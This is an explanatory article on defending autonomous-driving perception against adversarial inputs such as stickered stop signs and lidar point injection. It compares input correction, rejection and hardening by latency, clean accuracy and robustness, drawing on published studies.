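# Correcting adversarial inputs in autonomous driving perception: speed, clean accuracy and robustness

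## Adversarial inputs and the ways a driving system can respond

An automated vehicle uses neural networks to identify objects such as cars, pedestrians and stop signs from its sensor data. These networks work well on ordinary images but fail on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, though a person would still read it correctly. The standard example in driving is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which any driver would recognise but a network may label as a speed limit sign.

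Input correction is a family of defences that change the camera image or lidar scan before the network processes it, so that the network gives the right output. Whether it suits a moving vehicle depends on how fast it runs and how much it damages frames that no attacker has altered, which are almost all the frames recorded in driving.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks and defences, divides the vehicle's software into a sensing layer, a perception layer and a decision layer. A camera frame enters as a grid of pixel values. An object detector, such as a YOLO network, returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes across frames, so that a stop sign counts as one object as it grows larger from frame to frame. Planning software predicts where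 the moving objects will go and chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and braking. (Some research systems replace the whole chain with one "end-to-end" network that maps an image directly to a steering angle.) If the detector labels a stop sign "Speed Limit 45", the planner has no reason to stop, and the car can drive through the junction even if every later component works correctly.

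Lidar emits laser light and measures the reflections to produce a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions with no colour. An attacker therefore adds, moves or removes points. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment on a lidar simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, in which an attack that injected more than 60 false points reached average success rates of up to 90%. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) also lists a laser attack that deletes the points of a real obstacle, and a specially shaped object that hides a vehicle when placed on its roof. Image filters cannot be applied directly to point clouds because the points do not lie on a regular grid.

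### Small changes to the whole frame

Write x for the original image and f for the network. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and keeps its size within a budget ε:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022) complete the definition with a function h for human judgement, requiring that h(x′) = h(x) while f(x′) ≠ f(x). The size of the change is usually measured by the max norm, so a limit of ε means that no pixel value may change by more than ε.

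Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small changes can fool a network. A unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. No pixel value changes by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 of them.

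Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this to a whole network in one step. It computes how the model's error J would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (pixels run from 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

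Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take a smaller step α each time and, whenever the image leaves the set S of allowed perturbations, move it back to the nearest allowed point (the projection Π):

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The model's final errors clustered tightly, which led to the conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become a usual test of a defence. But the conjecture covers only perturbations inside the allowed set S, and a bright sticker changes pixels by far more than a small max-norm budget allows.

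Both methods compute a value for every pixel of one particular image. To use them on a car, an attacker would usually need access to the data stream between the camera and the network. Changing the scene does not achieve the same thing, because the camera may not register such faint changes, printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and an attacker cannot control the background behind a road sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an exception, a translucent dotted sticker on the camera lens that affects the image without anyone touching the sign, though it still requires access to the vehicle.

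### Printed patches

An adversarial patch changes only one region of an image, but with no limit on how much it changes that region. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) optimised a patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that the same printed patch would work in scenes the attacker had never photographed. A standard image classifier shown a banana and a notebook on a table answered "banana" with 97% confidence, but answered "toaster" with 99% confidence when the printed patch was placed beside them. The paper warned that defences built for small perturbations may not work against large, visible ones confined to one area.

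The stickered stop sign comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They reasoned that an attacker without control over a vehicle's systems can still modify the objects the vehicle depends on. Their algorithm restricted the perturbation to the surface of the sign, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and optimised it over photographs from many distances and angles. The resulting black and white stickers caused a classifier to label the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

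The team had built that classifier itself and gave it cropped pictures of signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites a follow-up in which the same attack did not fool the object detectors of the time, which must also find the sign in the scene. Evidence from commercial cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, and 28 of their 30 test combinations had no effect. The stickered sign is useful for comparing defences, but results from it don't reliably predict how often a production car would fail.

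### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Against a commercial car, whose software is closed, the practical black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker computes the patch on a public model and hopes it also works on the car's model.

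For input correction, the important question is whether the attacker knows about the correction step. An oblivious attacker does not, while an adaptive attacker takes the step into account and can search for a sticker that survives it. NIST's white-box category includes adaptive attacks, but papers often use the label more loosely. Kao and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker knows everything about the target classifier, but the attacks they describe are aimed only at that classifier, so the attacker is oblivious in the terms used here. A high score in a "white-box" test may therefore be little evidence of how well the defence would withstand an adaptive attacker.

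### Four responses to the stickered sign

Suppose the car approaches the sign and its network returns "Speed Limit 45".

The system can reject the input. Deng and colleagues describe feature squeezing, which runs the network on the original image and on a copy with fewer colour levels, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. Ignoring the reading then removes the false speed limit but does not recover the stop sign, and discarding the whole frame also loses the pedestrian beside the sign. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this objection to detection methods, and gives the stop sign as a use case for pairing a detector with correction so that the car still stops.

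Correction aims to recover the label "Stop" from the same image. Simple methods blur or compress the image to try to destroy the perturbation. Purification uses a learned model to rebuild the image so that it resembles ordinary data, which here should mean a sign without stickers. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* attacks the suspect image a second time to recover its original label, though this can fail when the second attack uses a different scheme from the first. All of these methods take time, and any of them can damage a clean frame. Deng and colleagues consider such a loss on normal inputs unacceptable in a safety-critical vehicle. A gate, meaning a detector that decides which inputs go to the correction step, limits the damage, but it can miss an attacked sign and leave the stickers in place, or send a clean sign through correction by mistake.

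Hardening changes the network instead. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the correct labels for them. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between the model's weights and the attacker:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum is the training, and E is the average over the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used a simpler version with FGSM, which cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A hardened network would classify the stickered sign as "Stop" without an extra step during driving, provided the training covered stickers of that kind. However, the training takes a long time, and Yan and Yin report that it lowers accuracy on clean images.

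The last option is to give the suspect reading less weight and rely on other sensors, a stored map or earlier frames. Lidar can confirm that a pedestrian is standing in the road but provides little information about the word painted on a sign, so the map and earlier frames matter more for the stop sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for under three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has passed it.

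Such memory helps against some attacks and hurts against others. An attack that hides a sign must succeed in every frame where the system could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. Over ten independent frames, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each frame would succeed overall in about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰), while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time would succeed in about 65%. Real frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the asymmetry. The stickered stop sign involves both kinds of attack, because the attacker wants the system to miss the stop sign and read a speed limit instead. Adding other sensors does not fully solve the problem either. Yan and Yin describe an attack designed to fool cameras and lidar together.

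### The claim, and how to judge a defence

Kao and colleagues argue that in autonomous driving "we can neither discard the input nor have the time" for corrections that require heavy computation. They use this to justify their method, which uses explainable AI (XAI, techniques that show which pixels drove an output) to choose the parts of an image to repair. But a vehicle could discard an input if the map, the other sensors and the neighbouring frames supplied enough information in its place, and it could use a correction that ran within the time available. Kao and colleagues measured neither condition. They used still images, assumed an accurate attack detector and reported no running times.

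Papers use conflicting labels for these defences. Kao and colleagues call correction, such as filtering an image, "pro-active" and rejection "passive". Deng and colleagues call only hardening "proactive" and call both detection and correction "reactive". The names rejection, correction and hardening avoid this conflict.

Whether any of these defences is worth having depends on its speed, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is performance on unaltered inputs with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is performance on attacked inputs, and it can't be interpreted without naming the attack because the score varies from one attack to another. For example, one network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 46% against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against attacks transferred from other models.

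Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the output based on it. In a system with a gate, a clean frame is normally delayed only by the gate, while a suspect frame is also delayed by the repair. Average latency over ordinary driving will therefore be low even if the correction is slow on the stickered stop sign.

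## How much time one frame allows, and when it can be dropped

A correction step shares its time with everything else the vehicle computes between the camera and the brakes. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, divide the reaction time of a driving system into three parts:

t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here t_sensor is the wait between an event, such as a car cutting in, and the next sensor frame. At 30 frames a second it can reach 33 ms. The term t_module is the total computing time in perception, prediction and planning, and t_bubble is the time a frame spends idle, for example while the previous frame still occupies the next module.

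Correcting the image adds to t_module. It can also lengthen t_bubble, because a learned correction would normally share a graphics processor (GPU) with the perception networks, and current driving software lets only one job use the GPU at a time. Liu and colleagues measured data transfers to the GPU that took 0.47 ms on average but 19 ms in the worst case. A correction timed on an otherwise idle GPU will therefore run faster than it would in a car.

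### Average and worst-case delay

Liu and colleagues connected two widely used driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware, to a simulator. Apollo took 74 ms on average to turn sensor data into a control command, and 203 ms in the worst case. Autoware took 102 ms on average and 210 ms in the worst case. These slow cases, called tail latency, matter more for safety than the average.

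The neural networks caused little of the spread, since they do much the same calculation whatever the image contains. Most of it came from other steps, such as post-processing and planning, and from programs competing for memory and the GPU. In heavy traffic, prediction took about 1.5 times as long and planning about 1.8 times as long. So the system tends to be slowest when many road users are nearby, which is also when it has the least time to spare.

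Apollo already has something similar to a gated correction. When one of its networks reports low confidence, a heavier module checks the result, which adds at most about 28 ms.

The formula leaves out the delay before the planner takes a new object into account. To avoid reacting to objects that don't exist, the software starts tracking an object only after detecting it several times in recent frames, and the planner ignores it until then. If the rule were three detections at ten frames a second, the planner would ignore a pedestrian for 200 ms after the first detection. An attack or a faulty correction that spoils one of those detections adds another frame to the wait.

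Liu and colleagues also changed the scheduling so that the planner could deal with nearby obstacles first. This cut Apollo's average delay to 52 ms and its worst case to 124 ms. Across 329 simulated emergencies, crashes fell by about 93% in Apollo and 61% in Autoware. They chose scenarios that demand fast reactions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary driving, but the results suggest that 80 ms can determine the outcome of an emergency.

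### Delay as distance

A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of vL during a delay of L. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a delay of 20 ms corresponds to 0.6 m, 200 ms to 6 m, and one second to 30 m. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add this distance to the braking distance, where a_max is the strongest deceleration the car can achieve:

d_stop = v² / (2·a_max) + vL

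A car travelling at 30 m/s and decelerating at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop. A 200 ms correction adds 6 m. If the car could only just have stopped before an obstacle without the correction, the delay makes it hit the obstacle at almost 10 m/s (35 km/h), because braking removes more speed per metre as the car slows. Even a 20 ms delay would leave an impact speed of about 11 km/h.

### How firm the usual limits are

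Authors often quote 100 to 150 ms as the limit for the whole system. Liu and colleagues take "typically <150 ms" from a 2018 study of driving hardware by Lin and colleagues and compare it with 700 to 1,500 ms for human drivers. The figure is based on the expectation that a machine should react much faster than a person, and isn't a threshold beyond which cars crash. Liu and colleagues say no single standard covers all scenarios.

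Some driving software also uses 100 ms as the interval between results. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe an Autoware configuration in which a timer starts the perception chain every 100 ms, and Apollo merges its sensor data ten times a second to match its lidar. This interval doesn't limit how old a result may be when it reaches the brakes.

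Liu and colleagues estimated limits for particular situations by delaying the control command further and further until the simulated car crashed. Subtracting Apollo's own delay gives a rough idea of the time left for a correction:

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Limit | Left after Apollo's average delay | Left after Apollo's worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10 m | 622 ms | 548 ms | 419 ms |
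| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10 m | 411 ms | 337 ms | 208 ms |
| Car cuts in closely | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms | 162 ms | 32 ms |
| Road user emerges from behind an obstruction | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms | 86 ms | none (44 ms over) |

The last two columns are calculated from measurements from one simulator and one computer, so the exact values matter less than the range. A 100 ms correction would be harmless in the first two situations, but in the last one it would take longer than the time available, even when Apollo runs at its average speed.

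The stickered stop sign is much less urgent. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking gently at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m to stop. If it can read the sign from 60 m away, it has 22.5 m, or 1.5 seconds, to work out what the sign means before it must brake. But the same image may contain a pedestrian, and correcting the whole frame delays the detection of both.

A production system shows that 150 ms is not a hard limit. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) reports that a driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility took 296 ms on average from the camera shutter to the planner's output. Its budget was 350 ms, which leaves an average of 54 ms for any new step. That budget excludes separate allowances for capturing the image and moving the vehicle. The paper does not derive the 350 ms figure, and its measurements come from stationary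 and predefined scenarios, so the delay could be longer in dense traffic.

### Why parallel processing doesn't remove the delay

The Sony Honda computer starts a new cycle every 100 ms even though each frame takes about 296 ms. It can do this because it works on several frames at once, each at a different stage.

If a correction stage takes 80 ms and has its own processor, the system still produces ten results a second, because no stage takes longer than the 100 ms cycle. But every result is 80 ms older, which raises the average delay to 376 ms and puts it over the budget. A stage that took 150 ms could also keep up if two processors handled alternate frames, but each frame would still arrive 150 ms late. A paper that reports only frames per second therefore leaves out the delay, which determines how far the car travels before it reacts.

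When components run in fixed cycles, a small overrun can cause a long delay. In the company's earlier design, a merging step waited at fixed intervals for all the sensor branches. Saito and colleagues found that when one branch missed its slot, the result came a full cycle later. A correction that finished 5 ms too late could have delayed the result by 100 ms. Their new design removes this wait, though every component on the main path still has to finish within its cycle.

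Sign recognition runs on a side branch in this computer, and its results join the main path when they are ready. A correction applied only to that branch would delay sign recognition but not pedestrian detection on the main path. A slow correction is therefore easier to accommodate for signs than for general object detection.

### Scoring an output when it arrives

An ordinary accuracy test compares a detector's output with the frame it was computed from, however long the computation took. Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed streaming evaluation in 2020 to include the delay in the score. At each moment, it compares the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are by then.

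A stationary car's detector might take 200 ms to output a perfect box around a pedestrian crossing in front of it. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, they will have moved 0.3 m by then. A box 0.5 m wide and the pedestrian's true outline would then share only 25% of their combined area. A common scoring rule requires at least 50%, so the detection would count as a miss. With a delay of 20 ms, the overlap would be 89%.

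A correction that raises accuracy on still images can therefore lower it on a moving scene. Streaming evaluation detects this on recorded video with accurately labelled object positions. It doesn't measure driving, because the outputs never steer the car. Khalil and Kwon (2026) likewise note in *PLM-Net* that the method provides a metric and a benchmark for perception but no remedy for vehicle control.

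### Driving with added delay

To find out how delay affects driving, researchers have to let the delayed outputs control a vehicle. Weng and Yun did this in the CARLA driving simulator, without an attacker. Their network turned images from one camera directly into driving commands. They added each delay by holding the previous command for longer, and ran every configuration 12 times over four routes with different amounts of traffic.

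With delays of up to 100 ms, the car finished at least 11 of the 12 runs and collided in at most three. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and Weng and Yun describe a "cliff" around that delay. At 200 ms, the car finished at most one run and collided in at least ten.

This does not confirm a general 150 ms limit. There were only twelve runs, and in the tests at 100 ms and above, the interval between commands grew with the delay. At 200 ms the car was acting on old images and receiving only five new commands a second, and either could have caused the crashes.

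Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Beyond Planning* on which of the two matters more. They tested their driving system DIVA on 52 difficult simulated routes, with perception results that were 100 ms old and arrived at reduced rates. In one version, the car held its last command until the next perception result arrived. In another, the controller computed a new command 20 times a second from the last perception result, adjusted for the car's movement since then.

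At five perception results a second, the driving score collapsed in the version that held its commands between results, but hardly changed in the version that kept updating them. Holding commands too long may therefore explain a good part of the sharp drop that Weng and Yun found. This is encouraging for slow corrections, because a vehicle could keep steering smoothly while it waits for a repaired image.

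DIVA had some advantages, though. Its training included randomly delayed perception, and the test varied the rate of perception while keeping the basic delay at 100 ms. The adjustment also accounts only for the car's own movement, so it can't add a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the last image.

Weng and Yun also tried using more computing time only where it was needed. Their system used low-resolution images by default and switched to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light. Red-light violations fell from 42 to 15 in one setting, with no collisions. The system needed the exact locations of the traffic lights, which a map could supply. Deciding when to run input correction is harder, because maps don't show which signs have had stickers put on them.

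### Predicting across the delay

If the software knows how old an image is, it can estimate what has changed since. Khalil and Kwon built PLM-Net to do this. It leaves an existing lane-keeping network unchanged and adds a second network that predicts the right steering angle for several possible delays. The system measures the actual delay and interpolates between the predictions.

They tested it in a simulator at about 60 km/h. With a constant delay of 200 ms, the average steering error relative to the same car driving without delay fell by 62%, from 0.19 to 0.07. When the delay varied between 0 and 350 ms, the error fell by 79%. The additional network took only about 3.6 ms per frame.

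PLM-Net improved the car's path on most measures. With the 200 ms delay, however, the area between the car's path and the lane centre over the full track rose from 23,045 without PLM-Net to 39,523 with it, although the paper's text lists this as an improvement. The tests involved only steering, at a fixed speed and with no traffic.

Prediction works well for lane keeping because the road ahead is already visible in the delayed image. Commercial software in the Sony Honda computer uses a simpler version of the same idea. When results from the side branches arrive late, it moves each object forward as if it had kept a constant speed. Neither method helps with a pedestrian who was hidden behind a parked car when the camera took the image, which is the case with the least time in the table above.

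Prediction doesn't correct a wrong label either. If the detector has classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45", the software can accurately predict where the sign will appear in the next frame and still keep the wrong speed limit.

### Dropping one frame and dropping a hundred

A driving system can discard a single frame, contrary to Kao and colleagues' claim that it cannot discard an input, and some driving software does so routinely. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the software of a race car built to drive at 75 m/s. Each module keeps only the newest message in its queue, so a module that falls behind skips the older data and continues with the latest.

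At 30 frames a second, each frame covers 33 ms, or 1 m of travel at 30 m/s. If one frame is lost, a tracker can easily fill the gap for an object it already follows by continuing the object's recent motion. The loss matters more when the object is new, because the tracker has no motion to continue and needs several detections before it starts following the object.

Stickers, however, stay in view as long as the sign does. A car that can recognize a sign from 60 m and approaches at 15 m/s has it in view for four seconds, or about 120 frames. If the system rejects every frame in which it detects the stickers, the car drives the whole approach without that camera, which is longer than ordinary tracking keeps an undetected object. If the stickers were there from the start, the tracker never had a correct "Stop" label to carry forward.

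The system could instead discard only the region around the sign and keep the rest of the image, including the pedestrian beside the sign. A stored map could supply the missing stop sign if the sign was there when the map was made, but a temporary sign at roadworks would be lost. So Kao and colleagues' claim holds only when an attack persists and affects something no other source can replace.

### The cost of false alarms

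Rejection also removes clean frames. A camera at 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames a minute, so a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of clean frames drops 18 of them every minute. A car with eight such cameras would lose 144 a minute.

These errors probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If low sun or an unusual advertisement triggers the detector once, it will probably trigger it again in the next frame, and the car could lose the camera for seconds at a time. The tracker could cope if the errors were scattered at random, since two rejections in a row would then occur about once every six minutes per camera, and three in a row about once every nine hours. A false rejection rate averaged over unrelated photographs doesn't show whether rejections cluster, so researchers would need to report the longest run of rejected frames in continuous driving.

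The vehicle's response to an alarm matters even more than the number of alarms. Losing eighteen frames a minute may be tolerable, but braking eighteen times a minute would make the car undriveable. A system with one camera that braked on every alarm would need a false alarm rate of roughly one in a billion frames to brake falsely only once in 10,000 hours. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps, but each additional frame adds 33 ms, and waiting helps less when false alarms tend to occur in consecutive frames.

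### Handing over and stopping

In general, a vehicle that can no longer rely on its perception can either prompt a human to take over or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre to reach a safe state.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets rules for handing control to the driver and for the manoeuvre that stops the car if the driver does not respond. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the system asks the driver to take over, unless a severe failure allows it to begin immediately. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 30 m/s, it covers 300 m during the ten seconds and another 112 m while braking to a stop at that limit. A handover can therefore deal with a camera that has stopped working properly, but it comes far too late for one stickered sign. Driverless vehicles have nobody on board to take over, so they depend on the stopping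 manoeuvre alone.

These fallbacks exist for timing failures as well as attacks. Yano and Azumi argue that developers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines, because computing times depend on the scene and on what else is running. Autoware therefore keeps duplicate copies of the components it needs for an emergency stop, some on a second computer. During that stop, the car estimates its position from its own motion. A correction step that sometimes runs too long would make the car use this fallback more often.

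Sagmeister and colleagues' race car responds to faults at three levels. For minor faults, the car slows to a halt while the rest of its software keeps running. If the planner stops sending valid paths, the car brakes as hard as it can along an emergency path that the planner calculated in advance. If the control software crashes or the car loses track of its position, the car steers straight ahead and brakes at a preset pressure.

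The stronger responses leave the car less able to adapt. While it follows the emergency path, it accepts no new paths, so it cannot steer around a vehicle that moves into its way. Sagmeister and colleagues also note that a race car's speed makes emergency braking unsafe in some situations. On a public road, the danger is often a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s and the front one brakes to a stop for no visible reason. If the driver behind brakes equally hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, they need a gap of at least 45 m to avoid a collision, and many drivers follow more closely.

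A failure can also spread through the software. In the same race car, modules stop sending data when they can't produce a meaningful result, and other modules treat the missing data as a failure. During a test in Abu Dhabi, a crash in the software that reads the position sensors shut down the position estimate and then the controller, and the car braked hard within a fraction of a second. This was the right response to losing its position. But if a camera module stopped sending data whenever it rejected a frame, it could trigger an unnecessary stop. It would be safer for the module to report that it is withholding one reading and for the planner to temporarily give the camera less weight.

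An attacker can also exploit an overly strong response. If the car brakes whenever its detector raises an alarm, any pattern that triggers the detector will stop the car. Such a pattern is probably easier to make than a sticker that turns "Stop" into "Speed Limit 45".

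## Weighing the loss on clean frames against the gain under attack

Even a correction that finishes in time can make a car's perception worse overall, because it also alters the frames that nobody has attacked. Suppose a system scores C on clean frames and R on attacked ones. A correction applied to every frame lowers the clean score by L and raises the attacked score by G. (L is a loss of accuracy here, not a delay.) If p is the share of frames under attack, the average scores are:

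without correction: (1 − p)·C + p·R

with correction: (1 − p)·(C − L) + p·(R + G)

The correction changes the average by pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when

p > L / (L + G)

In an invented example, a detector labels 90% of objects correctly in clean frames and 20% in attacked ones, and a correction changes these figures to 89% and 70%. L is 1 point and G is 50 points, so the correction raises overall accuracy only if more than 1 frame in 51, or about 2%, is under attack. The stickered stop sign stays in view for about 120 frames, so to reach that share the car would have to pass such a sign about every three and a half minutes.

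If the car met one stickered sign in 100 hours of driving, p would be about 0.001%. To break even, the correction could lose at most 0.0006 points on clean frames, or about one object in 180,000. Researchers would probably need more than a million labelled objects to measure a loss that small.

### What the average hides

The rule counts every error equally, but a missed pedestrian can cost a life, while a misread billboard usually costs nothing. Suppose that preventing one error under attack is worth k times as much as avoiding one new error on a clean frame. The condition becomes:

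p > L / (L + kG)

With one stickered sign in 100 hours, the hypothetical correction breaks even at a k of about 1,800. A k that high is conceivable if the new errors on clean frames are mostly harmless, for example if they last a single frame and the tracker fills the gap. But if the correction blurs away small, distant pedestrians, k could be close to 1. A single figure for clean accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study would need to report the loss by object type and distance.

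The average also assumes that attacks are spread at random over all driving, but an attacker can choose a junction with fast cross traffic at a busy time. As a car approaches that junction, almost every frame is under attack and the correction is clearly worth having, but on the rest of the journey it only lowers accuracy. The value of p may also depend on the defence. If developers omit the correction because attacks are rare, attacks could become more common.

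### Correcting only the suspect frames

A gate tries to switch the correction on only when it is needed. Let d be the share of attacked frames that the gate flags and a the share of clean frames that it flags by mistake. If the flagged frames are otherwise typical, the scores are:

clean accuracy = C − aL

robust accuracy = R + dG

If the hypothetical correction is applied to only a = 1% of clean frames and d = 90% of attacked frames, it lowers clean accuracy by 0.01 points instead of 1 point. Robust accuracy is 65% rather than 70%, because one attacked frame in ten is not corrected. The break-even share of attacked frames becomes aL / (aL + dG), or about one frame in 4,500.

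The gate multiplies the break-even share by roughly a/d. It protects clean accuracy only as well as it distinguishes attacked frames from clean ones. If it flagged both equally often, a/d would be 1 and the gate would bring no advantage.

However, flagged frames are unlikely to be typical. Low sun or heavy rain may cause a false alarm and also make objects hard to recognise, so the correction could do more damage on those frames than on average. The detection rate d also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker can look for a sticker that fools the network without triggering the gate, and finding one would bring robust accuracy back down towards R.

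Several correction methods, including ADAV, a defence for driving video, use a gate to decide which images to correct. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) reports that detecting attacks before purification can raise clean accuracy, because natural images are not purified unnecessarily. *FlowPure* (2025) uses the purifier itself as the detector. The purifier moves an image step by step towards ordinary data, and attacked images tend to move faster at first, so a threshold on initial speed can flag them. These detection results are preliminary.

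An experiment with deepfake detectors shows that a gate can fail on clean images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to detect attacks by measuring how a model's response changed after a simple smoothing filter. It reported AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is chance. For one model, the AUROC was 0.997 when the unattacked images were clean fakes, but 0.530 when they were genuine images compressed as JPEGs. At 0.530, any threshold that caught most attacks would also flag most of the compressed images. A gate tuned on uncompressed frames could fail in the same way in a car whose cameras compress their video.

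### Average and worst-case time

If q is the share of frames that the gate flags, the added times are:

average time = t_gate + q·t_correction, where q = p·d + (1 − p)·a

worst-case time = t_gate + t_correction

Suppose the gate takes 3 ms and the correction 80 ms. If the gate flags 1% of ordinary frames, they add an average of 3.8 ms per frame, but 83 ms to a flagged frame. In the earlier example of a road user emerging from behind an obstruction, Apollo's average delay left 86 ms, so the gated correction would barely fit, and it wouldn't fit when Apollo ran slowly. Always-on correction would add 80 ms to every frame, so the gate greatly reduces the average added delay in ordinary driving but makes flagged frames 3 ms slower.

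Hardening avoids this problem because it adds no step. The table compares the three designs, using the invented figures for correction:

| Design | Loss on clean frames | Gain under attack | Added time, unflagged frame | Added time, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on correction | 1 point | 50 points | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Gated correction | 0.01 points | 45 points | 3 ms | 83 ms |
| Hardening | depends on the training | depends on the training | none | none |

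The break-even rule applies to hardening as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, hardened several YOLO detectors against attacks that fill an image with false objects. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. For the detector YOLOv5s, the results under an attack called Overload were:

| Images | Clean mAP, before and after | Attacked mAP, before and after | Break-even share |
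|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC (general photographs) | 0.733 → 0.689 | 0.045 → 0.533 | 8% |
| MS-COCO (general photographs) | 0.513 → 0.436 | 0.079 → 0.367 | 21% |
| BDD (driving images) | 0.507 → 0.346 | 0.047 → 0.265 | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the others and is approximate, because mAP over a mixed set of images isn't exactly the average of the separate scores. The driving images gave the worst trade, with about a third of clean mAP lost. Wang and colleagues point out that road users are small in these images, which leaves a large background where an attacker can create false objects. A defence may therefore look much better on general photographs than it would be in a car.

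### Attacking the gate

A gate makes processing time depend on the image, which gives an attacker a new target. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *GateDrain* on a system that divides image classification between a small device and a remote server. The attacker digitally altered images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the study did not test a driving system.

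A small network on the device labels each image in 1.30 ms. If the probabilities of its two most likely labels differ by less than 0.72, the device sends the image to a larger network on the server, which takes 27.4 ms. This gate checks for low confidence rather than an attack, but its timing follows the same formula as gated correction.

On clean images, the small network was 74.25% accurate and the large one 90.81%. The gate sent 45.99% of the images to the server, and the combined system reached 89.83%. That is higher than the roughly 82% predicted by weighting each network's overall accuracy by its share of the images, because the gate leaves the small network the images that are easy for it. So researchers can't calculate the accuracy of a gated correction from separate overall scores, and have to measure it on the frames that the gate flags.

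The attack used PGD to narrow the gap between the two most likely labels, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. On 1,000 test images, it raised the share sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. An attacker who could see only whether an image went to the server still reached 88.5%, with at most 31 observations per image. The attack also lowered the accuracy of a separately trained server network, from 90.6% on the clean versions to 82.4% on the altered ones.

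The average computing time per image roughly doubled, from 13.9 to 28.7 ms, but waiting times grew much more. Gu and colleagues simulated a server that could process 36.5 images a second and served a system receiving 50. When half of the 50 came from the attacker, the server had to process about as many images as it could handle, and a queue built up. The time within which 99% of the other users' server requests finished rose from 166 ms to 1,737 ms, about ten times as long. The increase ranged from 2 to 13 times depending on how regularly the images arrived.

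No one else uses a car's correction step, but the car's own frames can form a queue. With the invented times, each flagged frame takes 83 ms to process, while a new one arrives every 33 ms. On one processor, the car could handle only about 12 of the 30 frames a second during the whole approach to a stickered sign, and would have to drop the rest. Any pattern that triggered the gate would cause this slowdown, just as it would trigger the brakes in a car that brakes on every alarm. A filter that does the same calculation on every frame can't be slowed down in this way.

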